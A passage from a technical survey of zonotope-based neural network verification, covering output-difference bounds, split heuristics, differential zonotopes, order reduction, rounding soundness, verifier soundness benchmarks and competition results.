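y0 = 3ε0 + 2ε1 - 2 and y1 = ε0 + 2ε1.

Taken separately, y0 lies in [-7, 3] and y1 in [-3, 3]. These ranges overlap, so they prove nothing. The difference is

y0 - y1 = 2ε0 - 2,

which lies in [-4, 0]. It is never positive, so the property holds. The shared ε1 has disappeared, and the coefficient of ε0 has fallen from 3 to 2.

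For a classifier with ten labels, one matrix product subtracts each of the other nine scores from the correct label's score. If all nine differences have positive lower bounds, the predicted label cannot change anywhere in the input set.

Some properties forbid two conditions from holding together, and checking each condition separately is too weak to prove them. If y0 = 1 + ε1 and y1 = 1 - ε1, each output can exceed 1, but never both at once. Proving this requires checking whether any single choice of values for the noise symbols satisfies both conditions. This check is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that takes longer to solve than adding up absolute values.

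### Reading the final coefficients

The output's affine form also shows where its width comes from. The coefficient of an input symbol measures how strongly the output responds to that input in the linear approximation. The coefficient of a symbol added by a neuron's activation function measures how much that neuron's error band contributes to the width.

With the chord, x2 contributes 0.3017 of the 0.4843 in the bound on y1 - y2, and the error band of each of the two neurons contributes 0.0913. With DeepZ's slope, the two error bands make up 88% of the total.

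The ledger continues through deeper layers. Suppose a third Sigmoid neuron receives 2(y1 - y2), whose range with the chord is ±0.9686. On this interval, the slope is 0.2321 and the half-width 0.0065, so the output is

0.5 + 0.1401ε2 + 0.0424ε3 - 0.0424ε4 + 0.0065ε5.

The new coefficient of ε3 is its old value multiplied by the weight and the slope, 0.0913 × 2 × 0.2321. A perfect enclosure of the third neuron on this interval would barely reduce the error, because almost all of it comes from the first two neurons.

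The error coefficients also limit how far the computed upper bound can be from the true maximum. Let k be the centre of the output, I the total size of the input coefficients and E the total size of the error coefficients. The computed upper bound is k + I + E. When each input symbol is set to whichever of -1 or 1 raises the output, the linear part equals k + I, and the network's real output differs from it by at most E. The true maximum therefore lies between k + I - E and k + I + E. For y1 - y2 with the chord, that range is 0.1191 to 0.4843.

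A small E means that the bound is nearly exact. If k + I - E is above the property's limit, the property is false, and the chosen input is a counterexample. Similarly, Trapiello and colleagues stop refining when the size of the error part is below a set tolerance and the bound still violates the property, because further refinement is unlikely to help.

E can be larger than the amount of precision lost, though. For y1 - y2, E is 0.1826, but the bound is only 0.0222 too high. The rest of E covers real curvature in the network, which no straight line can match.

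### Using the ledger to decide where to split

When a bound is too loose, verifiers can divide the problem into smaller cases, and the zonotope's coefficients help them choose how. PyRAT, for example, can split the range of one input. It scores each input by multiplying its coefficients on the outputs by the width of its range, then splits the input with the highest score. *ReCIPH* (Durand et al., 2022), which describes this approach, reports up to one to two orders of magnitude fewer subproblems on test networks that included ACAS Xu.

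PyRAT can also split on a ReLU neuron, treating positive and negative inputs separately. The score for such a split is the neuron's error coefficient at the output multiplied by an estimate of how much each case would change the neuron. Lemesle and colleagues note that this score leaves out two effects. Fixing the sign of one ReLU's input can also fix the sign of others in later layers, and the new constraint can reduce the error at other neurons.

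For each input symbol, Trapiello and colleagues divide the size of its final generator by the size of its original one, then split the symbol with the largest ratio. They compared this rule with every possible sequence of splits on a small Tanh network that models a robot arm and has only two inputs. The rule needed 8 splits to prove that one output stays below 1.2. The shortest sequence that worked had 7 splits, and only 18 of about 54,900 sequences of that length succeeded.

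The two-neuron network shows how such scores can mislead. In the chord's form for y1 - y2, ε1 has coefficient 0, so both scores for inputs favour x2. Yet the difference does depend on x1. With x2 = 1, it is 0.4621 at x1 = 0 and only 0.2215 at x1 = 1. The affine form hides this dependence inside ε3 and ε4. Splitting each input's range at 0 and using the chord again gives:

| split | bound on y1 - y2 |
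|---|---|
| none | 0.4843 |
| on x2 | 0.4717 |
| on x1 | 0.4657 |

Input x1 has coefficient 0 but is the better one to split, because it accounts for two thirds of the width of each neuron's input interval. Splitting on x1 would prove a limit of 0.47, but splitting on x2 would not.

A better score would trace each error symbol back to the inputs that widened its neuron's interval. The verifier VeryDiff does something similar. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, it keeps a table of influences with one row per input and adds a column for every new noise symbol.

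### Comparing two networks

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeryDiff to prove that a network still behaves like the original after engineers remove some of its weights to make it smaller. Running both networks on the same zonotope and subtracting the outputs gives a sound but usually loose bound on the difference. The input symbols mostly cancel, but the error symbols do not because each network adds its own.

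Even for two identical copies of a ReLU neuron with the input interval [-1, 1], subtraction gives ±0.5 instead of 0. (*Differential Zonotopes* prints ±1 for this example, because it uses an error coefficient of 0.5, twice the correct value.)

Teuber and colleagues therefore carry a third set of affine forms alongside the two networks, which represents the difference between them at every layer. They call it a differential zonotope. It starts at 0, since both networks receive the same input. If the networks' values before a linear layer are x and y, with difference Δ = x - y, the difference after the layer is

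W1 Δ + (W1 - W2) y + (b1 - b2).

Here W1 and W2 are the weight matrices, and b1 and b2 are the constants. The rule is exact. The second and third terms are small if the two networks have similar weights.

For ReLU, they rewrite ReLU(x) - ReLU(y) as ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - Δ), so that the enclosure can use the bound on Δ. This helps because ReLU's slope is never below 0 or above 1, so the difference between the outputs always lies between 0 and Δ. If Δ lies in [-d, d], then

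0.5Δ + 0.5d εnew

is a sound enclosure. Its half-width depends on how far apart the two networks are, and the width of the neuron's input interval no longer matters. For identical copies, d is 0 and the result is exactly 0.

VeryDiff handles ReLU networks, but the same reasoning works for Sigmoid, whose slope lies between 0 and 1/4. If two Sigmoid neurons have input interval [-3, 3] and their inputs never differ by more than 0.1, their outputs differ by at most 0.025. Subtracting their two chord enclosures gives a bound of 0.1509 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.0913 = 0.198, about eight times as large.

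When proving that two networks' outputs stay within a fixed distance of each other, VeryDiff had a median speedup of more than tenfold over earlier tools in eight of nine comparisons. But the differential zonotope did not help prove that two classifiers always choose the same label. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to any method that tracks differences. When two labels are almost tied, a tiny difference between the networks can make them choose different labels, so a small bound on the difference is not enough to prove that they agree.

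### Comparing two runs of the same network

*Differential Zonotopes* adapts the idea to two copies of one network that receive slightly different inputs. The aim is to prove global rather than local robustness, meaning that small input changes cannot alter the label anywhere in a large input region.

The difficulty is in the starting zonotope. Suppose an input lies in [0, 1] and the two copies' inputs may differ by at most 0.1. The paper goes through several encodings that fail:

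- If both copies use the form 0.5 + 0.5ε1, they always receive the same input, so the analysis misses every pair of different inputs.
- If each copy has its own symbol, the forms allow the inputs to differ by as much as 1.
- If the second copy is the first plus 0.1ε2, its range becomes [-0.1, 1.1], and the analysis may report failures for inputs outside the region.

The solution is to share most of the range and give each copy a small symbol of its own:

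x = 0.5 + 0.45ε1 + 0.05ε2,

y = 0.5 + 0.45ε1 + 0.05ε3.

The difference is 0.05ε2 - 0.05ε3, which lies in [-0.1, 0.1]. These forms contain exactly the pairs in [0, 1] that differ by at most 0.1, because every such pair has a point 0.5 + 0.45ε1 within 0.05 of both numbers. In general, for an input interval with centre c and radius r and a largest allowed change p, the shared coefficient is r - p/2 and each of the two separate coefficients is p/2. The paper calls the result a differential halo zonotope and includes a proof, checked by the proof assistant Isabelle, that the encoding is exact.

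The paper's tool, TwoSafe, splits by halving the range of a noise symbol. Halving ε1 gives the overlapping intervals [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], and every allowed pair lies entirely within at least one of them. Cutting [0, 1] at 0.5 for both copies would miss pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51, which lie on opposite sides of the cut.

A useful classifier has to change its label somewhere, so some pairs of nearby inputs will get different labels. The paper therefore considers only pairs where the network is confident in both answers. If the top label's softmax probability exceeds τ, its score leads every other by more than ln(τ/(1 - τ)). For τ = 0.9, the lead is more than 2.20. In a violation, label j leads label k by that much in one run and k leads j by that much in the other, so the gap between their scores changes by more than 4.39. A tight bound on the difference between the runs can rule this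 out. TwoSafe uses a linear program to check all the conditions together.

The main test network recognises physical activities from 561 sensor measurements and has 500 ReLU neurons. For changes of up to 0.001 in inputs scaled to [-1, 1], TwoSafe proved the property at all five confidence thresholds tested, from 0.6 to 0.99, in at most 13 seconds each. The previous method ran out of memory on this network, and its published tests used networks with at most 15 ReLU neurons.

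Larger changes were harder to verify. For changes of 0.01, TwoSafe proved the property at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, ran out of time at 0.7 and 0.8, and found a real violation at 0.6. This network had also been trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. On a particle classifier from CERN with only 80 ReLU neurons, TwoSafe could not prove or disprove the property at thresholds of 0.6 or 0.7 within two hours, even for changes of 0.001.

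## Keeping the computation affordable and sound

In a Sigmoid network, almost every neuron adds a noise symbol, which becomes a new column in the generator matrix. Each later layer has to process all the columns collected so far.

### Counting symbols and multiplications

Consider a network with 100 inputs and three layers of 1,000 Sigmoid neurons. Most of the work is the product WG of the weight and generator matrices:

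| layer | symbols before | multiplications for WG | symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 million | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1.1 billion | 2,100 |
| 3 | 2,100 | 2.1 billion | 3,100 |

The zonotope takes 3.21 billion multiplications in total, about 1,500 times the 2.1 million needed to run the network on a single input. If the neurons were ReLUs and a fifth of them had input ranges that crossed 0, there would be only 700 symbols at the end, and the total would fall to 0.81 billion.

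A program can avoid some of this work because the newest columns form a diagonal block. Multiplying W by a diagonal matrix only rescales W's columns, which takes a million multiplications instead of a billion. Doing this in layers 2 and 3 reduces the Sigmoid network's total to 1.21 billion.

The total still grows with the square of the depth, because each layer adds a matrix product and makes every later one larger. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, give the same growth rate for CROWN, the method that α,β-CROWN builds on, which bounds each neuron by working backwards through all the earlier layers. With 30 layers instead of three, the example network would have 30,100 symbols and, without the shortcut, need about 438 billion multiplications.

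### Merging noise symbols

Order reduction keeps the number of symbols under a limit. The *order* of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its number of dimensions, which here is the number of neurons n in the layer. To bring the order down to ρ, the usual method takes four steps:

1. Score each generator by how much precision the zonotope would lose without it.
2. Keep the (ρ - 1)n generators with the highest scores.
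3. For each neuron, add up the absolute values of its coefficients in the remaining generators.
4. Give each neuron one fresh noise symbol with this sum as its coefficient.

The last two steps replace the low-scoring generators with a box. The result is sound because the merged symbols can never change a neuron's value by more than the sum of their absolute coefficients. In the 30-layer network, limiting the order to 5 after every layer cuts the multiplications from 438 billion to 135 billion.

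The method comes from Girard (2005), *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes*. It scores each generator by summing the absolute values of its entries and subtracting the largest. A generator that affects only one neuron scores 0, and a box represents it exactly. Each symbol that an activation layer has just added affects only one neuron, so merging these symbols into the box loses no precision.

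*Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) ranks generators by length instead. This is simpler, but it can waste a place on a long generator that the box would have represented exactly.

Lemesle and colleagues refer to Kashiwagi's *An Algorithm to Reduce the Number of Dummy Variables in Affine Arithmetic* (2012) for choosing which symbols to merge in PyRAT. Kashiwagi scores each generator by ab/(a + b), where a and b are its two largest absolute entries. A generator on its own traces a line segment, and the score is half the distance from that segment to a corner of the box around it, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate.

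The two criteria can rank generators differently. A generator with 100 entries of 1 scores 99 under Girard's criterion and 0.5 under Kashiwagi's, while one with two entries of 10 and zeros elsewhere scores 10 and 5. Girard's criterion would keep the first generator and Kashiwagi's would keep the second.

The network with two Sigmoid neurons from the previous section shows what merging costs. With the chord, its zonotope has the generators (0.3017, 0.3017), (0.1509, -0.1509), (0.0913, 0) and (0, 0.0913). Suppose the program may keep one of them and must box the rest. Both criteria keep the first. The box then has a radius of 0.1509 + 0.0913 = 0.2422 for each neuron, and the bounds change as follows:

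| quantity | four symbols | three symbols |
|---|---|---|
| y1 alone | 0.5439 | 0.5439 |
| y1 - y2 | 0.4843 | 0.4843 |
| y1 + y2 | 0.7860 | 1.0877 |

Merging doesn't change the ranges of individual neurons, because the box preserves each neuron's total. The bounds become looser when a later layer combines neurons. Before merging, the two entries of (0.1509, -0.1509) cancelled in the sum, but now they belong to different symbols, so their magnitudes add. The new bound on the sum is even looser than the 0.9051 from plain intervals.

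Keeping the second generator instead would have preserved the bound on the sum and raised the bound on the difference to 1.0877. The best choice therefore depends on the next layer's weights, which neither criterion takes into account. Merging input symbols also destroys the coefficients a verifier needs to decide which input to split, so it can make sense to exempt these symbols from merging.

Other methods replace the box with a shape that fits the merged generators better. *Orthogonal Transformations* first rotates the coordinates to line the box up with the main directions of the generators it replaces. *RAZeR* (2026) distinguishes boxing from absorption, Scott's method of lengthening some of the kept generators until they cover the discarded ones. If (0.1, 0.1) is discarded and (0.3, 0.3) is kept, lengthening the second to (0.4, 0.4) loses no precision, whereas a box would break the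 link between the two coordinates.

### How errors grow with depth

Each error band widens the input intervals of the next layer, which then needs wider bands itself. Suppose every neuron in a layer has the input interval [-1, 1], where the chord's half-width is 0.0071. A neuron in the next layer sums 100 of their outputs with weights of size 0.2. In the worst case, the errors all add together and increase the radius of its input interval by 100 × 0.2 × 0.0071 = 0.14. An interval that would have been [-1, 1] becomes [-1.14, 1.14], where the half-width is 0.0101, over 40% more. The layer after that receives 0.20 of new error instead of 0.14, plus whatever remains of the first layer's error.

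For Sigmoid neurons centred near 0, the half-width grows roughly with the cube of the interval's width. Small errors therefore cause much smaller ones and die out, while larger errors can keep growing. This growth is limited because the chord's output range for a Sigmoid neuron is never wider than 2, so each Sigmoid layer bounds the effect of errors from earlier layers. ReLU's error has no such limit and is proportional to the interval's width, so if the weights are large enough, the error grows by a constant factor in every layer.

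Repeated calculations are the hardest case. Stolfi and de Figueiredo plot a function whose values quickly converge to about 0.559 when it is applied repeatedly, but interval arithmetic gives wider ranges each time. Affine arithmetic avoids this widening in the two iterations they plot.

In a longer test, Fingerhut and colleagues trained networks to predict the water levels in two connected tanks four seconds ahead, then fed each output zonotope back in as the next input, for up to 40 steps. They trained three networks at each depth and started each one from 20 small boxes, for 60 runs per depth.

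- With three layers, every enclosure stayed finite. The enclosures were 1.3 times as large as the sampled set of true states at first and 4.3 times as large after 33 steps.
- With eight layers, the median size passed 10^6 after eleven steps and reached 2.9 × 10^37 after 30. In 26 of the 60 runs, the calculation failed altogether.

Meanwhile, the true set shrank by more than four orders of magnitude.

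Order reduction seemed a likely cause of the divergence, since the program had cut the zonotope to order 20 after every step with Girard's method. Fingerhut and colleagues repeated the eight-layer test with orders from 10 to 200, on the tanks and on a pendulum. Raising the order from 20 to 200 made the enclosure after 20 steps about ten times smaller, with most of that gain reached by order 100. But the median step at which the enclosure became more than 100 times too large did not change for either system. Merging symbols made the divergence somewhat worse but did not cause it, so the main source must be the error bands.

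A threshold is a more likely explanation for the result than the number of layers alone, because 33 passes through three layers make 99 layers, more than the 88 in 11 passes through eight. If one pass overestimates the set by less than the real system shrinks it, the next input set is smaller and its bounds are tighter. If it overestimates by more, each pass makes the next one worse. The eight-layer runs fit this pattern, since 19 stayed below a size of 10 while the other 41 exceeded 1,000.

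The growth is much milder in a single pass. On networks that approximate a wavy curve, with inputs that varied by 0.05 either way, the zonotope was 1.08 times as large as the true output range with two layers and 1.38 times as large with eight. The size of the input set matters more than the number of layers. In a test with ten times that variation, the zonotope was 1.77 times as large as the true range when 20 inputs varied and 360 times as large when 100 did. It was 2.6 times as large when only two of the 100 inputs varied. The networks with 100 inputs fitted their data poorly, so these figures only show the trend. One remedy is to train the network so that its sets stay small.

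### Rounding errors

The formulas so far assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds almost every result. In double precision, the usual format for numerical work, each operation has a relative error of up to about 10^-16. In single precision, which is common on graphics processors, the limit is about 6 × 10^-8. These errors are far smaller than a typical error band, but they can still leave a true value just outside the computed bound, which invalidates the proof.

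For plain intervals, *directed rounding* keeps the bounds sound despite rounding error. The processor can round results in a chosen direction, so the program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For affine forms, rounding each coefficient away from zero is not enough. Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out that this changes how the quantity relates to others that share the same symbol.

For example, suppose a computer keeps only two decimals, and let x = ε1 and z = x/3. Rounding the coefficient of z away from zero gives z = 0.34ε1, whose range contains every value of z. But the program then computes x - 2z as 0.32ε1, with the range [-0.32, 0.32], while the true value can be as high as 0.333.

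Their solution is to round the coefficients in any way and put a bound on the total rounding error into a fresh noise symbol. Here this gives z = 0.33ε1 + 0.01ε2, and x - 2z becomes 0.34ε1 - 0.02ε2, which contains all the true values. In a network, this need not add any columns. A linear layer's rounding error affects each neuron separately, as does the error band of the activation function that follows, so a program can multiply the bound on the rounding error by the slope and add the result to the band's half-width.

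Singh and colleagues' DeepZ instead stores every coefficient as a small interval. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, then adds an allowance for the order of additions. That order matters because, in double precision, (10^16 + 1) - 10^16 gives 0, whereas (10^16 - 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A network may therefore return slightly different outputs on different hardware, and DeepZ's bounds are meant to cover these outputs too.

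PyRAT's sound mode accounts only for the rounding errors of the analysis itself, so its bounds hold for the network as a mathematical function. *TAO* (2025) warns that proofs over real numbers can certify networks that fail when a computer runs them in floating point.

PyRAT's guarantee also makes it slower, because the sound mode runs only on a CPU. PyRAT cannot change the rounding direction on a graphics processor, so users with large networks, who need one most, have to give up the strict guarantee to use it. In principle, a program could avoid this by using ordinary rounding and adding a precomputed bound on its error, which would make the bands slightly wider.

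### A sound band for one Sigmoid neuron

Most of the Sigmoid calculation does not have to be accurate. Any slope can give a sound band, so a program can treat the rounded slope as its exact choice and be careful only afterwards:

1. Round l down and u up, including any rounding error in the affine form.
2. Compute the slope a and the extreme points in ordinary arithmetic.
3. Compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on σ(x) - ax at l, at u and at each extreme point inside the interval.
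4. If the computed extreme points may be off by h, widen the result by 0.05h² at each end. This is the same margin as for GELU, Kh²/2, with K = 0.1, because Sigmoid's second derivative never exceeds 0.0963 in size.
5. Choose any c near the midpoint of the lowest and highest bound. Set δ to the larger distance from c to either bound, rounded up.

Step 3 needs both ends of the interval because the residuals at l and u are no longer exactly equal once the slope is rounded. It also needs reliable sigmoid values, which depend on e^x. Directed rounding works for addition, multiplication, division and square roots, but most mathematical libraries do not guarantee it for e^x. The program can use a correctly rounded library, such as CORE-MATH, or widen each value by a proven error bound.

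*Reducing Overestimation in Interval Neural Networks Using Certified Polynomial Approximations and Partitioning* (Reyna-Cruz, Ruiz-Rohena et al.) gets such limits by replacing the function with polynomials. For Tanh on [-2, 2], it divides the interval into three parts and uses a degree-5 polynomial on each, with a certified error below 0.0004. This works well for single values but not for ranges. For Sigmoid on [-2, 2], the paper reports a range of [0.066, 0.934], while evaluating the function accurately at the two endpoints would give the true range, [0.119, 0.881].

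Very short input intervals cause a different problem, cancellation. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers removes their leading digits and leaves mostly rounding error. If l = 1 and u is larger by 8.9 × 10^-16, the Sigmoid values at the two ends differ by 1.7 × 10^-16. Double-precision numbers near those values are 1.1 × 10^-16 apart, so the computed slope is either 0.125 or 0.25, although the true one is 0.197.

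A wrong slope only widens the band, but cancellation when computing the half-width can make the band unsound. On [-0.00001, 0.00001], the chord's half-width is about 8 × 10^-18, far below the rounding error of the values that the formula subtracts, so the computed half-width may be zero or even negative. The tangent at the interval's midpoint m is safer on such intervals. If r is half the interval's width, the curve stays within 0.05r² of the tangent, so the program can find the half-width without subtraction. It still has to add the rounding errors in σ(m) and in the slope. Unlike a band with slope 0, this one preserves the link between input and output.

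### Testing for unsound bounds

The easiest test is to sample the residual densely. The program computes the band for many random intervals, evaluates Sigmoid at thousands of points in each, and checks that |σ(x) - ax - c| never exceeds δ. The test should include very short and very long intervals, intervals on one side of 0, and intervals that contain just one extreme point. It would immediately reveal the error in the Sigmoid formula printed in the PyRAT paper.

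Sampling the outputs of a whole network is a weaker test, since slack elsewhere in the network can hide a band that is too narrow. The tolerance also limits what a test can detect. Fingerhut and colleagues checked that their enclosures contained every sampled state, and every check passed. However, they allowed deviations of up to 0.1% of the sampled set's longest side, so the checks could catch serious mistakes but not rounding errors.

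Adversarial attacks are a more targeted kind of sampling. They follow the network's gradients towards inputs that violate the property. If an attack succeeds on a property that the verifier has "proved", the verifier has a bug. An attack that finds nothing is less informative. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 verification competition, where the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

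Zhou and colleagues therefore built networks with known counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen points by a very small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They discarded a planted point if an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, or a second suite of attacks, succeeded on its instance. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In two networks they examined more closely, the points were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs.

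The benchmark exposed false proofs in three of the four verifiers tested:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" false properties of two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image by their averages. Both tools use the same library, which assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug.
- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" all ten false properties of a Tanh network and 19 of 20 for two vision transformers. The exact cause is unknown.

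Average pooling is linear, so it needs no error band. A correct activation formula is not enough to make the bounds sound, because the code for simple layers like this one can also contain bugs.

PyRAT, the fourth verifier, made no false claims. This is encouraging, but a tool that always returns "unknown" would also pass. PyRAT could not handle the vision transformers, and on the networks with one convolutional layer it proved 25% of the ordinary properties, compared with up to 47.5% for other tools. Only 29 of the 206 counterexamples are in Sigmoid or Tanh networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a version of the benchmark with only ReLU, so it does not test a tool's Sigmoid code.

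A machine-checked proof can rule out mistakes that tests miss. LeanCert's *Affine Arithmetic*, a library for the proof checker Lean, has soundness theorems for the exponential, the logarithm and tanh. The theorem for tanh is that if an affine form represents a number v for some valid choice of noise symbols, the computed output form represents tanh(v). But these theorems cover only the versions that use plain intervals and discard the link between input and output. The library also defines tighter, tangent-based versions that keep the link, but its documentation lists no soundness theorems for them.

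## What the bounds prove on real networks and how to tighten them

### DeepZ's experiments

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ in 2018 on two collections of small images: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They took the first 100 test images of each and tried to prove that changing every pixel by up to ε could not change the label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 allows each pixel to change by a tenth of its full range. On their larger ReLU networks, the results were:

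| images | hidden neurons | ε | proved | average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

Singh and colleagues trained all of these networks with DiffAI, a procedure that computes bounds during training and penalises the worst case within them, so the high percentages don't apply to ordinary networks. Training on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes, helped less reliably. On CIFAR-10, fully connected ReLU networks trained this way were not much easier to verify than undefended ones.

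The Sigmoid and Tanh networks also learned from adversarial examples. For fully connected MNIST networks with about 3,000 neurons, DeepZ proved 74% of the properties at ε = 0.03 with either function. For a convolutional network with 4,804 neurons at ε = 0.1, it proved 82% with Sigmoid but only 33% with Tanh. Tanh is steeper and curves more sharply. On the input interval [-1, 1], DeepZ's half-width is 0.342 for Tanh and 0.034 for Sigmoid. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fully connected networks showed no such gap. (For CIFAR-10, the text gives 82% for Sigmoid at ε = 0.012, but the plot ends at 0.0012, so the text probably lacks a zero.)

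These Sigmoid results understate what zonotopes can prove, since DeepZ's min-range slope gives much wider error bands than the chord.

### Where zonotope tools stand now

More recent results come from the annual verification competition, where a tool gains 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers then rescale the totals on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, PyRAT came third and CORA fourth among seven tools in 2025. In 2026, PyRAT stayed third, though its score went from 78% to 77% of the winner's. CORA fell to sixth, and its score dropped from 63% to 45% of the winner's.

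Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, also uses zonotopes, along with several other methods. The AI coding agent Claude Code wrote it over two months, and it reached 97% of the winner's score.

PyRAT gave no wrong answers in 2026. The results that Ladner and colleagues report for individual benchmarks show where it does well. The last three columns count the properties that each tool proved true:

| benchmark | networks | PyRAT | CORA | α,β-CROWN |
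|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 139 | 137 | 139 |
| dist-shift | distorted digits, ReLU and Sigmoid | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| ml4acopf | power grids, ReLU, Sigmoid and trigonometric functions | 34 | not entered | 62 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs, 3,072 inputs | 88 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | photographs, 9,408 inputs | 75 | 0 | 139 |
| LSNC | stability of a drone controller, 6 inputs | 0 | not entered | 68 |

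Zonotope tools usually match the winner when only a few inputs vary, as in dist-shift, where the digit is fixed and only a short code describing its distortion changes. But PyRAT proved nothing on the stability benchmark, even though it also has few inputs.

On dist-shift's Sigmoid network, the SuperSimple baseline proved 53 of the 64 true properties. It bounds the network with straight lines and never splits the problem, so further refinement could prove at most 11 more.

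### Splitting the input set

If the first bound is too loose, the simplest remedy is to split the input set into smaller boxes and analyse each one. The property holds on the whole set if it holds on every box. PyRAT keeps a list of undecided boxes and analyses them one at a time. If the property holds on a box, PyRAT discards that box. Otherwise, it splits the box along the input that seems to matter most, judging by the coefficients. It stops when the list is empty or when it finds a counterexample.

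Lemesle and colleagues compared this method with several others. LinearizeNN, one of their benchmarks, contains controllers with four inputs that steer an aircraft on the ground. The times are totals for all 186 ACAS Xu properties:

| method | ACAS Xu proved (of 186) | ACAS Xu disproved | ACAS Xu time | LinearizeNN proved (of 60) | CIFAR-100 proved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain zonotopes | 4 | 13 | 27 s | 3 | 0 |
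| constrained zonotopes | 42 | 13 | 137 s | 10 | 8 |
| plain, splitting inputs | 133 | 45 | 3,377 s | 58 | not tested |
| constrained, splitting inputs | 138 | 47 | 2,921 s | 58 | 8 |
| constrained, splitting ReLUs | 83 | 42 | 11,022 s | 19 | 32 |
| hybrid zonotopes | 22 | 14 | 18,184 s | 11 | 0 |

On ACAS Xu, splitting raised the number of proofs from 4 to 133 and took about 18 seconds per property on average. The method works for any activation function, including Sigmoid, because each box is an ordinary verification problem with shorter input intervals.

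Splitting inputs can create too many boxes to check. Halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network once gives 32 boxes, but halving every input of a CIFAR-100 image would give 2^3072, more than 10^900. Splitting therefore produced no CIFAR-100 proofs beyond the eight that constrained zonotopes had found without it.

The zero for plain zonotopes on CIFAR-100 comes from a benchmark whose designers removed every image that CROWN could verify without splitting. The remaining images were meant to be too hard for a single pass with straight-line bounds.

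Splitting can also make a bound worse. In the network with two Sigmoid neurons, which receive 2x1 + x2 and 2x1 - x2, the chord gives these upper bounds on y1 - y2 when x2 ranges over [-1, 1]:

| range of x1 | upper bound |
|---|---|
| [-1, 1] | 0.4843 |
| [0, 1] | 0.4657 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.4627 |
| [0, 0.25] | 0.4681 |

The last box lies inside the one above it, yet its bound is looser. As the input intervals shrink, the chord gets steeper, which narrows the error bands but increases the coefficient of x2. In the last box, the larger coefficient loosens the bound more than the narrower bands tighten it. A program can avoid this by keeping the smaller of the old and new bounds, since a bound for a box also holds for every part of it.

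### Narrowing the search to possible violations

CORA combines splitting with a method that repeatedly encloses the inputs that might violate the property. The basic idea works on the same two-neuron network. Suppose the property is y1 - y2 ≤ 0.47. The first analysis gives

y1 - y2 = 0.3017ε2 + 0.0913ε3 - 0.0913ε4,

which can reach 0.4843. The two error terms contribute at most 0.1826, so a violation requires 0.3017ε2 to exceed 0.2874. This means that x2, which equals ε2, must be greater than 0.9525.

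The program can discard all other values of x2 and repeat the analysis with x2 in [0.9525, 1] and x1 in [-1, 1]. The neurons' input intervals shrink to [-1.0475, 3] and [-3, 1.0475], and the new upper bound is 0.4690. This proves the property with two analyses and no splitting. Like input splitting, this method works for Sigmoid without changes.

### Adding constraints on the noise symbols

A *constrained zonotope* is a zonotope whose noise symbols must satisfy linear inequalities. These can remove combinations of neuron values that the network can never produce. For each ReLU neuron whose input interval crosses 0, PyRAT keeps the usual error band and adds two constraints, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, where x is the neuron's input and y is its output.

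Computing a range is then harder than adding up absolute values, because the noise symbols no longer vary independently. Finding the exact minimum requires solving a linear program. PyRAT instead uses a *dual bound*, which is faster to compute and sound at every stage of the search.

Take ReLU with the input x = ε1, whose enclosure is y = 0.25 + 0.5ε1 + 0.25ε2, and suppose the next layer computes z = y + 0.25x. The true minimum of z is -0.25, at x = -1. The affine form for z is

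0.25 + 0.75ε1 + 0.25ε2,

which gives a lower bound of only -0.75. But y is never negative, so subtracting a positive multiple of it can only make z smaller. For every λ ≥ 0,

z ≥ z - λy = 0.25(1 - λ) + (0.75 - 0.5λ)ε1 + 0.25(1 - λ)ε2.

The right-hand side is an ordinary affine form, so its minimum is easy to calculate:

| λ | lower bound on z |
|---|---|
| 0 | -0.75 |
| 0.5 | -0.50 |
| 1 | -0.25 |
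| 2 | -0.75 |

Every row is a valid bound, and λ = 1 gives the exact answer.

With several constraints, each gets its own multiplier. Let z = z0 + z1 ε1 + ... + zn εn, and let constraint k require that gk0 + gk1 ε1 + ... + gkn εn ≥ 0. For any multipliers λk ≥ 0, a lower bound on z is

z0 - Σk λk gk0 - Σj |zj - Σk λk gkj|.

PyRAT improves the multipliers by gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step search used to train neural networks. The best multipliers give the exact minimum over the constrained zonotope, but the bound is sound even if the search stops early. Lemesle and colleagues chose this approach partly because standard solvers scale poorly and often ignore rounding errors.

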